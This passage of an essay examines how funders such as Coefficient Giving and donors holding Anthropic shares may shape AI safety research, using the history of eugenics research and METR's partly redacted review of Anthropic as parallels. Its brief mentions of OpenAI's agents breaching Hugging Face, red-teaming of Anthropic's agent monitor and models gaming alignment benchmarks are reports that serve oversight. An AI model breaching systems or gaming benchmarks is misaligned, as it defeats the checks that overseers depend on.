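The number of donors can grow without any change in who makes the decisions. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Coefficient supplies "a concentrated share" of the money and asks other funders to correct its blind spots. But Coefficient also offers to compile lists of grants for new donors, and it was already advising more than 20. If an Anthropic engineer gives $5 million on Coefficient's advice, the field gains a donor, but the same people still choose the projects. Coefficient also decides quickly. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute twelve days after the first conversation. Speed makes sense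 if powerful AI is a few years away, but it leaves fewer people in a position to object.

Coefficient is open about its theory of harm. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled the original case for working on AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That is an expected-harm argument, and it depends on whose harm counts. Berger also thinks philanthropy should back causes that have a strong ethical argument but wouldn't win a majority of votes. Cremer and Kemp object to a small group settling such questions for everybody. Berger's defence works well for research that nobody is obliged to act on, but less well for his hope that regulators will later hire the people Coefficient has funded.

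Coefficient does fund work on other harms from AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call for research on what AI will do to health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. That sum is 1–3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

Governments and companies pay for safety research too, though their contributions are harder to separate. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling superhuman systems. In a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp point to the UK's Alignment Project, whose backers include governments, companies, venture capital and philanthropists, so no single interest explains what it funds. Berger told Smith that government institutes struggle to keep their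 staff. Philanthropy may be part of the reason, since Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that he and Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, but haven't disclosed which nonprofit. The transfer addresses personal gain, but the nonprofit still becomes richer when Anthropic does, and outsiders can't check whether it pays for research on the company.

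Other funders have similar ties. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation has formal authority over OpenAI and owns 26% of it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

Much larger sums may follow Anthropic's flotation in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge Pollard values at $112 billion at the offer price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The pledges aren't restricted to AI, and some donors will prefer other causes, such as malaria nets. But 1% of the founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion,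 roughly what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The main example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face and had received $36 million from Coefficient. The example doesn't fit the argument very well, because most of Coefficient's money so far came from Facebook. The argument is reasonable as a forecast, though, because an investigator whose findings sharply lowered a company's share price could also reduce the next year's grants.

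Owning shares also gives a donor reason to prefer some kinds of safety work to others. Testing and alignment research help a company sell a product that customers trust, while a successful campaign to stop training new models would lower the value of the shares. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group to serve Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone can't establish that, since Coefficient might think a pause is bad policy or that this group would campaign for it badly.

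Tallinn's grants are evidence against explaining his funding by self-interest alone. He is an investor in Anthropic, but in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million of his money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's leaders want to halt the race to superintelligence, which would shut down Anthropic's main line of work. Most of the money was conditional on MIRI raising matching donations.

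Some of Anthropic's former allies have also turned against it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the flotation. This criticism suggests that Anthropic had not captured the whole field before most of the money arrived. It doesn't show whether people will be as willing to criticise the company after spring 2027, until which many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares.

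### People on both sides of a grant

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He now works at Anthropic, where he led the February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million. According to Campos and Schiff, critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up the development of dangerous AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy a say in the company's approach to safety. These two defences are in tension, because a company that can easily replace a donor's money has little reason to listen to the donor.

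Joe Carlsmith led the team at Open Philanthropy that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, including whether powerful AI would come soon and be dangerous. The funder was paying its own staff to test the premises of its grants, and a researcher who found them false would have been arguing against colleagues' work. The team published its research, so outsiders can check the reasoning. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) announced Carlsmith's move to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. Some movement between funders and companies is bound to happen in a field this small.

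The Survival and Flourishing Fund names most of its assessors, so outsiders can check for conflicts of interest. Two of the twelve in 2025 were Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI. The fund divides its assessors into three groups. Soares and Bourgon were in the main group, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, about 3% of the total recommended for it. A group concerned with freedom recommended the rest. The two could still have influenced the outcome, because the assessors discussed applications with one another, but the published amounts make it much less likely that they simply paid themselves.

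Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose study of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics is discussed in earlier sections, were also assessors in a third group, which was concerned with fairness. Readers should know that they helped distribute money in the field they were measuring, though this doesn't make their study wrong.

Recipients can protect themselves by refusing some donations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews Anthropic's risk reports, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. METR's rule doesn't obviously cover early investors such as Tallinn, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended giving METR $548,000 of his money. An auditor should check such a policy against the list of donors.

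Journalists who report on this need the same check. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, and Longview has given money to Transformer's publisher. Transformer discloses both facts in an article that criticises Coefficient's influence. This is reassuring about that article, but less so about whether funding affects which articles Transformer decides not to write.

### What funders turn down

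Coefficient expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. It has also said that some conservative policy groups may not suit Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. When other donors ask for advice, it can typically offer them projects it thinks are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If that estimate is right, Good Ventures passes over some excellent work for reasons other than quality.

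The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) publishes recommendations beyond what Tallinn paid for. But the list can't include projects nobody proposed. To find those, an auditor has to ask researchers what they decided not to apply for, or take a broad list of harms and look for the ones no grant addresses.

Even a complete list of grants may not settle what was neglected. The fairness assessors recommended $1.8 million, which was about 5% of the fund's total for 2025 and less than the $2–4 million the fund had planned. But applicants who had asked for consideration on fairness received $14.3 million, or 42%, because the other groups of assessors also backed them. Many of these applicants had asked for consideration on freedom too. People could therefore cite either 5% or 42% when arguing about whether the fund neglected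 fairness, and an auditor would have to read the applications to learn how much of the work was about fairness.

### Who pays for AI ethics and for the critics of AI safety

Foundations have given AI ethics much less than AI safety, as far as the published totals show. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative that also covers education and the arts. Its average of $100 million a year is about a tenth of what Coefficient alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. This comparison leaves out universities and public research councils, which pay many ethics researchers' salaries. Nobody seems to have totalled the funding for both fields on the same basis.

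These foundations also have a theory of harm, which is roughly that a handful of companies will decide the future of AI for everyone else. They therefore favour work on labour, democracy and corporate power, and a researcher who thinks the main danger is a model escaping control would probably have a better chance of funding from Coefficient. Their financial interests are less direct than those of a donor with Anthropic shares, but Mozilla gets most of its income from Google's payments for search traffic.

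AI ethics researchers also take money from technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science departments at four leading universities and found that 58% of the AI ethics faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The figure doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, but it means corporate funding isn't a reason to trust AI ethics research more than AI safety research.

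Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from several foundations, including the Rockefeller Foundation, which had once funded eugenics. DAIR's donors don't make its work eugenic, and the same is true of AI safety and its donors, just as Huxley's role doesn't discredit the World Wildlife Fund.

Loi and colleagues say that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". Whether they do depends on the comparison, and AlgorithmWatch, as an advocacy group, has its own interest in where donors put their money. Coefficient compared AI safety with climate change, which received about 20 times as much philanthropic money. That makes AI safety look neglected, but only to someone who already thinks the two dangers are comparable. The same spending looks enormous when compared with Humanity AI.

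Other critics object to AI safety because it might slow the industry down. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, partly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. On the other side, Transformer reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety rules. In both cases, people in the industry are trying to influence how the government regulates it.

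### Careers, venues and access to government

Funders also shape a field by paying to train people and give them somewhere to publish. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine four parts of the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another. A student might find the subject on a forum, get career advice from people who share its outlook, and then enter a competition judged by the same people.

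Some of the training figures fit this account. Coefficient has supported courses that enrolled more than 4,500 people, and the mentoring programme MATS, which reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. But most people who apply to MATS presumably want that career already, so we can't infer from the 80% how many entered the field because of MATS. Campos and Schiff add that early funders had to back people without the usual credentials because no university taught the subject. They also cite the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

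Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The cause isn't clear from co-authorship alone. Separate funders could produce this pattern, but so could the ordinary tendency to write papers with people who work on the same problem.

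Fellowships give funders a route into government. Loi and colleagues cite Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy, which they take as a demonstration of direct influence. The placement does show access, but Heinrich had already co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so his existing interest in AI more likely explains both the placement and his leading role. To demonstrate influence, someone would have to find a policy that Heinrich changed on a fellow's advice.

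Research on regulatory capture has concentrated on companies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The experts worried that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. The interviews record informed people's suspicions and don't measure how often companies gain influence in these ways. Agenda-setting matters most for a taxonomy, because a company that persuades officials to adopt its list of risks may not need to lobby them about each rule.

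### Measured effects of sponsorship

The best evidence on how funding affects research comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, the first ratio means about 64% of the manufacturer's studies would.

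The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and somewhat better on blinding. A sponsor can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by publishing only the trials that went well. An auditor who looked only at methods could therefore miss the effect of the funding.

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018), by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, reviews 36 studies of an earlier stage, the choice of research topics. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and found that companies tend to favour questions about things they can sell. Seven used internal company documents to show how industries had shifted whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and policy positions. In the other ten, researchers described their experience, and most knew that sponsorship could affect their choice of topic.

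Philanthropy resembles industry sponsorship more in its effect on which topics are studied than in its effect on results. The Cochrane figures can't simply be applied to Coefficient's grants, because Moskovitz doesn't make money when a study finds that AI is dangerous, as a drug company does when a trial favours its drug. But any funder with a theory of harm will fund some questions and not others, even if it has nothing to sell. A foundation can also have a reputation at stake. Berger says that Coefficient's early bets on AI "look quite prescient", and a finding that the danger was small would make them look less prescient.

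Donors who hold AI shares are more like the drug companies, except that they could gain from opposite findings. A finding that a model is safe helps to sell it, but a finding that AI is powerful and dangerous may also help a company whose reputation depends on being careful. Reviewers of AI studies would therefore need to record which company a donor has shares in and which company's model the study tested.

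### Telling influence from selection

If researchers with Coefficient grants mostly believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, the grants may have changed their minds, but Coefficient may also have picked people who already believed it. It may have funded work that others didn't, as Berger says of Redwood, which he thinks wouldn't exist without philanthropy. The researchers and Coefficient may also both be right. OpenAI's cancelled model and the breach of Hugging Face are much better evidence of whether they are right than any list of donors.

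A funder can change a field by choosing whom to pay, even if nobody changes their mind. If a field has ten researchers who study catastrophe and ten who study bias, and a funder pays for ten more who already wanted to study catastrophe, that subject's share of the field rises from 50% to 67%. A taxonomy compiled by counting papers will then make catastrophe look more important, although no one has learned anything new about it. The funding check is therefore still worth doing when a funder only selects people who already held their views.

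To measure influence on individuals, a researcher could compare people who received grants with people who narrowly missed them:

effect of the grant = change among recipients − change among near-misses

If recipients increased the share of their papers on loss of control from 20% to 50%, and the near-misses increased theirs from 20% to 40% over the same period, the grants would explain only ten points of the recipients' 30-point rise. The other 20 would reflect whatever was drawing everyone to the subject, such as more capable models. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of further recommendations includes projects that could serve as near-misses. Coefficient could enable a much larger study by sharing its rejected proposals in confidence with an independent researcher.

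A funder's departure can be better evidence than its arrival of whether money influences what researchers study, because funders often arrive when a subject is already growing. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying grants it had promised, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. If the recipients kept working on the same topics with less money, that would suggest the fund had selected people who already cared about those topics. If many switched to topics the remaining funders preferred, money was probably influencing their choices.

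Donations from Anthropic's employees will soon provide another chance to measure funders' influence. Before the employees can sell their shares in spring 2027, somebody could record what the likely recipients study, which companies they criticise and what policies they recommend. After the donations arrive, these organisations might still recommend a pause as often as before and report faults in Claude as readily as in other companies' models. If they criticised Anthropic less, while groups that had refused the money criticised it as much as before, that would be good evidence of influence.

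## Testing the evidence and arranging outside review

Even when an auditor knows who paid for a claim, somebody still has to test whether the evidence supports it. Several people did this early and competently for eugenics, and by 1925 critics had published many of the technical objections that historians repeat today. Yet the Eugenics Record Office stayed open until 1939, so an auditor also needs to know what it takes for a correct criticism to change anything.

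### What the critics found

David Heron, the eugenicist who attacked the American research in 1913, worked at the Galton Laboratory in London under the statistician Karl Pearson. He feared that careless American work would discredit eugenics. Allen summarises the errors Heron found in the papers on feeble-mindedness. Some descriptions did not match the case numbers in the tables. Healthy carriers of the supposed gene counted as normal in some places and as halfway to feeble-minded in others. Ratios that supposedly fitted Mendel's laws of heredity did not. Heron concluded that the Americans had gathered their data with "a decided bias in favour of a particular theory of heredity". Pearson's laboratory was sceptical of Mendelian genetics, so Heron may have been biased too, but any reader could check whether a table agreed with the text.

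In 1925 Thomas Hunt Morgan objected to the use of pedigrees as evidence of heredity. Families pass on poverty, habits and diet as well as genes, so drunkards and convicts will cluster in some families whether or not there is a gene for either. Because such a cluster is about as likely without a gene as with one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), a pedigree that shows it is almost worthless as evidence of a gene. Davenport, for example, had published pedigrees in 1916 showing the supposed inheritance of pellagra. The disease comes from a lack of the vitamin niacin, and relatives who eat the same meals tend to get it together.

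Herbert Spencer Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in 1924 that the same genes can produce very different results under different conditions. In the laboratory, geneticists could already see genetically identical fruit flies develop differently at slightly different temperatures. Jennings also sent written testimony to the House committee on immigration to counter Laughlin's claims about southern and eastern Europeans. Even Oscar Riddle, who worked at Davenport's own research station, said in 1928 that conditions mattered as much as genes.

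### Laughlin's prison ratios

Laughlin's claims about immigrants relied partly on a survey of prisons. In 1921 he asked superintendents across the country to list their inmates by nationality, and for each nationality he calculated:

score = share of prisoners ÷ share of the general population

A score of 1.0 meant a group had as many prisoners as its size predicted. Northern Europeans scored 1.0 or less, while southern and eastern Europeans scored well above it. Laughlin presented this gap to Congress as a difference in inherited tendencies.

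Joseph Gilman, who taught business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, published a reply in 1924. He pointed out that Laughlin had counted the prisoners in 1921 but had taken the population from the 1910 census. Invented numbers show how much this could matter for a group that was growing through immigration:

| Census used | Share of prisoners in 1921 | Share of population | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
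| 1910 | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |
| 1920 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |

The group appears to have twice as many prisoners as expected for its size when the old census is used, but the excess disappears with the new one.

Laughlin had noticed the gap between the dates and defended it. He argued that immigrants seldom go to prison as soon as they land, so the 1920 census would include many people who hadn't yet had time to offend, and the scores would be too low. This is a reasonable worry, but he left recent arrivals out of the population count without leaving them out of the prisoner count. A fair comparison would have sorted both prisoners and residents by year of arrival.

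Gilman also objected that Laughlin had ignored sex and age. State and federal prisons in 1916 held twelve times as many men as women, and immigrant groups included more men because men often came ahead of their families. Suppose men are twelve times as likely as women to be in prison, whatever their nationality. If 60% of a small immigrant group are men, compared with 50% of everyone else, the group will score about 1.17 even if it has no greater criminal tendency. Replies to the questionnaire also came disproportionately from the north-east, where many immigrants lived. Gilman's corrections show that Laughlin's scores couldn't establish whether some nationalities committed more crime than others, though they don't prove that the rates were equal.

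### The arithmetic of selection

Other calculations granted the eugenicists their genetics and asked how fast the remedy would work. Reginald Punnett's equation for sterilising everyone affected by a recessive gene, *q*₁ = *q*/(1 + *q*), covers one generation. Taking reciprocals extends it to many:

1/*q*₁ = 1/*q* + 1

Every further generation adds another 1, so after *n* generations the frequency is:

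*q*ₙ = *q* / (1 + *nq*)

| Affected people | Frequency of the gene | Generations needed, starting from 1 in 100 | Share of gene copies in healthy carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.032 | About 22 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 90 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0032 | About 306 | 99.7% |

Progress slows because sterilising affected people doesn't remove the copies of the gene in healthy carriers, who hold a growing share of those copies as the condition becomes rarer. At 25 years per generation, 306 generations would take more than 7,000 years.

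In 1917 Punnett used the Harvard geneticist Edward East's estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feeble-minded. Aylward and colleagues quote his conclusion that it would take "something over 250 generations, or about 8000 years" to reduce this to 1 in 100,000. The formula gives about 298 generations. Critics used Punnett's result to argue that eugenics was futile, but Punnett, a devoted eugenicist, wanted scientists to find a way to identify healthy carriers so that they too could be kept from having children. With East's estimate, about one person in ten would be a carrier. A purely technical criticism of sterilisation could therefore lead to a much larger programme, because it left the goal unchallenged.

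Ronald Fisher replied in 1924 that Punnett had inadvertently supplied "material for anti-eugenic propaganda". He emphasised the early generations, with a reduction of 17.4% after one generation and over 40% after three. Both figures assume that 1 person in 100 is affected at the start. With East's figure of 3 in 1,000, the reductions fall to about 10% and 26%, so Fisher's starting point made the policy look considerably better.

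Fisher also argued that feeble-minded people mostly married within the lowest social class. This would concentrate the gene in fewer families and leave fewer copies hidden in healthy carriers, so sterilisation would work faster. His evidence came from Henry Goddard, whom East had also cited for the claim that feeble-mindedness was recessive. Later researchers found embellishment and fabrication in Goddard's work, so Punnett and Fisher were arguing about what followed from evidence that neither should have accepted.

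The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose did more damage to eugenics by collecting better evidence. His 1938 survey of 1,280 cases of "mental defect" at Colchester found many different causes, both genetic and environmental. He later used Fisher's statistical methods to argue that a slightly better environment could, within one generation, outweigh any effect of fertility differences between groups.

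### Why the criticism took so long to matter

Little criticism of eugenics appeared in print before 1925, and most of it was in academic journals. Morgan resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association in 1915 because it claimed more than it could justify, but he gave his reasons in a private letter to Davenport. Allen reports that other doubters also kept to private correspondence. A newspaper reader could reasonably have concluded that geneticists supported eugenics. Published criticism increased after 1925, and Allen suggests that the immigration debates and *Buck v. Bell* prompted it. Many geneticists therefore spoke up only after the laws they might have influenced were in force.

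Many early critics of eugenics also wanted it to succeed. Alexander Carr-Saunders, a British biologist, criticised eugenicists in 1914 for neglecting the environment, but still signed the Eugenics Society's appeal to geneticists in 1927. Critics like him could improve the methods without questioning whether anyone should decide which people had children.

Davenport learned to concede a point without changing his work. In a 1928 article on crime, he agreed that environment and heredity probably both contributed to every case, but spent the rest of the article on hereditary criminals. An auditor who finds a limitation acknowledged in a report should therefore check whether the calculations account for it.

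Professional societies were reluctant to speak out. In 1934 E. C. Richardson, a rabbit breeder who belonged to Britain's Genetical Society, wanted the society to contradict a Nazi official who had defined Jews by their percentage of "Jewish blood". Its president, J. B. S. Haldane, opposed the Nazis and supported Jewish refugees, but he worried that "more harm would be done by splitting the society than good by protesting". He advised Richardson to propose a motion anyway. Members voted ten to five against letting their committee comment on heredity in the press.

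### The Carnegie reviews and the closure of the office

The Carnegie Institution, which paid for the office, could have acted much earlier. In 1923 its president, John Merriam, asked Morgan and other geneticists to assess all the work done under Davenport at Cold Spring Harbor. They told him most of it was second-rate or third-rate and poorly planned. Virginia's sterilisation act and the federal law restricting immigration did not pass until 1924.

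Formal reviews followed, but accounts differ on the dates. Allen dates the visiting committees to 1930 and 1937 in one passage, and to 1930 and 1935 in another. *Statement on Eugenics Research* (Isaacs, 2020), an official statement by a later president of the institution, dates the damning review to 1935. There were probably two reviews, in 1930 and 1935, and the 1937 date is probably a mistake.

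The 1930 committee criticised Davenport and Laughlin for relying on their field workers' subjective judgments. The later committee found that hardly anyone had used the records, and that the office was spending too much on "a futile system for indexing" them. As Allen quotes it, the committee also objected that only a person's close friends could know about traits such as a sense of humour or "holding a grudge". It considered even records of hair form and eye colour nearly worthless when an untrained observer had made them.

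The institution stopped funding the office at the end of 1939. Scientific failure was a good reason to close it but doesn't explain the timing, since the same faults had been apparent in 1930 and 1935. The people in charge had changed. Davenport had retired, Laughlin's health was failing, and the engineer Vannevar Bush had succeeded Merriam at the start of 1939. Eugenics had also become more embarrassing because the Nazi government had made it national policy. But embarrassment about Germany can't explain the 1930 review, which came before the Nazis took power. The reviews probably gave the institution grounds for closing the office, and the new circumstances made it easier to act on them. Allen thinks scientific criticism must have mattered but says it isn't clear how much.

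### Four conditions for a useful review

The history suggests four conditions:

1. **Access to the data.** Heron could find contradictions in published papers, but someone had to visit the office to learn that its huge index was hardly used.
2. **Independence.** Reviewers need to be free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Some of them should also doubt the purpose of the work, since a panel of eugenicists might have recommended only better pedigrees.
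3. **Publication.** Legislators and judges can't take account of a review they never see.
4. **Power to stop the work.** Somebody has to be able to act on the findings, even if the reviewers can't do so themselves.

| Review | Access to the data | Independence | Published at the time | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, 1913 | Published papers | Rival laboratory, shared goal | Yes | None |
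| Merriam's inquiries, 1923 | Unclear | Mixed, since Morgan had sat on the office's board | No | Merriam had it |
| Gilman, 1924 | Laughlin's published figures | Yes | Yes | None |
| Visiting committee, 1935 | The office's records | Chosen by the funder | Apparently not | Carnegie had it |

The critics who published had no power over the office, and the people who did kept the advice they received private. If Merriam had published the geneticists' replies in 1923, Laughlin would have found it harder to present himself to Congress as speaking for science.

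Reviewers who are given power may suppress good research that contradicts the consensus. A panel of eminent scientists in the 1910s might have blocked Morgan's criticism and approved Davenport's pedigrees. It is safer to let reviewers stop the use of a finding, for instance in a law or a product launch, than to let them forbid research on the question. The Carnegie Institution could have told Laughlin to stop advising Congress while it checked his figures.

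### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Few reviewers have had as much access to an AI company as METR had at Anthropic in 2026. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because faster progress leaves people less time to find and fix problems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

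METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't be surprising either. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the best estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

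Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, reveal that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A reader therefore knows roughly what is missing, but can't rework the estimate. Gilman caught Laughlin's error because he knew which census Laughlin had used, and a redaction could hide that kind of detail.

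In November, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply either the full report or the missing information. White (2026) called the material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". There are good reasons to withhold some of it, since giving competitors Anthropic's methods could make matters worse if AI progress is already dangerously fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits, so its safety argument can't be taken on trust. The company could let a second team, with no ties to METR or Anthropic, reanalyse the data in confidence and publish only whether it got a similar answer. The three groups of pathologists did this kind of check when they read the same slides of rat livers, and their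 disagreement was the most informative result.

METR's access revealed that Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was closer to a factor of two than readers of an earlier public report would have guessed. In August, the company had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, though the public wording may have been literally correct. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR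 thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

#### How independent METR is

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company, and the company gives METR's team access much like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company and too small, and that it has no authority Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

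METR's published record suggests that these ties haven't made it uncritical. In October 2025, it judged that Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report were justified on balance (METR, 2025). But in May 2026, it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Its objections included a small sample and poorly framed questions in a staff survey. Similarly, Morgan gave Merriam a harsh opinion despite having sat on the Eugenics Record Office's board. Social ties could still affect which questions METR asks or how it interprets ambiguous evidence, and a few critical reviews can't rule that out.

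The objection about power is harder to answer. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't halt training or block a release. To give METR that power, a regulator or Anthropic's board would have to commit in advance to acting on particular findings. METR's small size may be easier to fix, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Some reviews require less trust in the reviewer because the company can check the results itself. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's engineers can test whether each vulnerability is real, but they can't test an overall judgment that risk is "low" in the same way.

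### Reviewing AI safety as a field

Reviewers of one company's report usually accept the research field's assumptions. METR asked how quickly AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, but not whether this deserves more attention than discrimination by the company's models. Heron asked whether the pedigrees supported a particular theory of heredity, but not whether feeble-minded people should have children. An auditor who relies on METR's figures should therefore still check the risk ranking in which they appear.

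Even the factual claims can be hard to review. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" AI safety is premature because companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned to game it. Morgan similarly complained that nobody could measure the inheritance of feeble-mindedness before agreeing on what it was. Cotra wants companies to publish evidence so that many people can help develop the standards, which would also guard against a small group of evaluators settling them privately.

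AI safety has no equivalent of the Carnegie committees, but a large funder such as Coefficient Giving could set one up. The funder might draw 100 funded papers at random and give the reviewers the data and code. Reviewers should include specialists in AI safety, researchers from outside the field, and people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. If 30 of the 100 papers failed to replicate, the true failure rate would probably be between about 21% and 39%. The funder should decide beforehand what failure rate would change its grants, and should publish the result whatever it is.

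A committee like this could find errors in experiments, but it couldn't decide how much future generations should count. It should therefore report on value judgments separately and let dissenting members publish their own statements. Funders of AI ethics research should arrange the same kind of review, because a study of biased hiring models can have a bad sample or an undefined outcome just as easily as a study of deception by AI agents.

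### Apologies and late investigations

The Carnegie Institution apologised for its eugenics research on 12 August 2020, more than eighty years after it closed the office. Isaacs wrote that its support had made the institution "complicit in driving decades of brutal and unconscionable actions" by governments. He acknowledged that mainstream American scientists had supported eugenics at the time.

Isaacs's history is less satisfactory than his apology. He wrote that it was "not until 1935" that a review panel found the research worthless, omitting the advice Merriam received in 1923 and the 1930 review. He also described the researchers as people who had "sought to pervert scientific inquiry" to justify their prejudices. Some may have, but that description makes the problem look like one of bad individuals. The institution kept paying for the work even though it had competent critics, and well-meaning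 people could easily repeat that failure.

In 2023, the American Society of Human Genetics documented and apologised for past harms of human genetics research. Britain's Genetics Society (formerly the Genetical Society) instead sought an independent account of its links with eugenics. Its executive committee and the editors of its journal, *Heredity*, invited three historians and a geneticist to write the account in February 2021, after critics said an article in the journal defended Fisher's eugenics. Aylward and colleagues published the account in April 2026.

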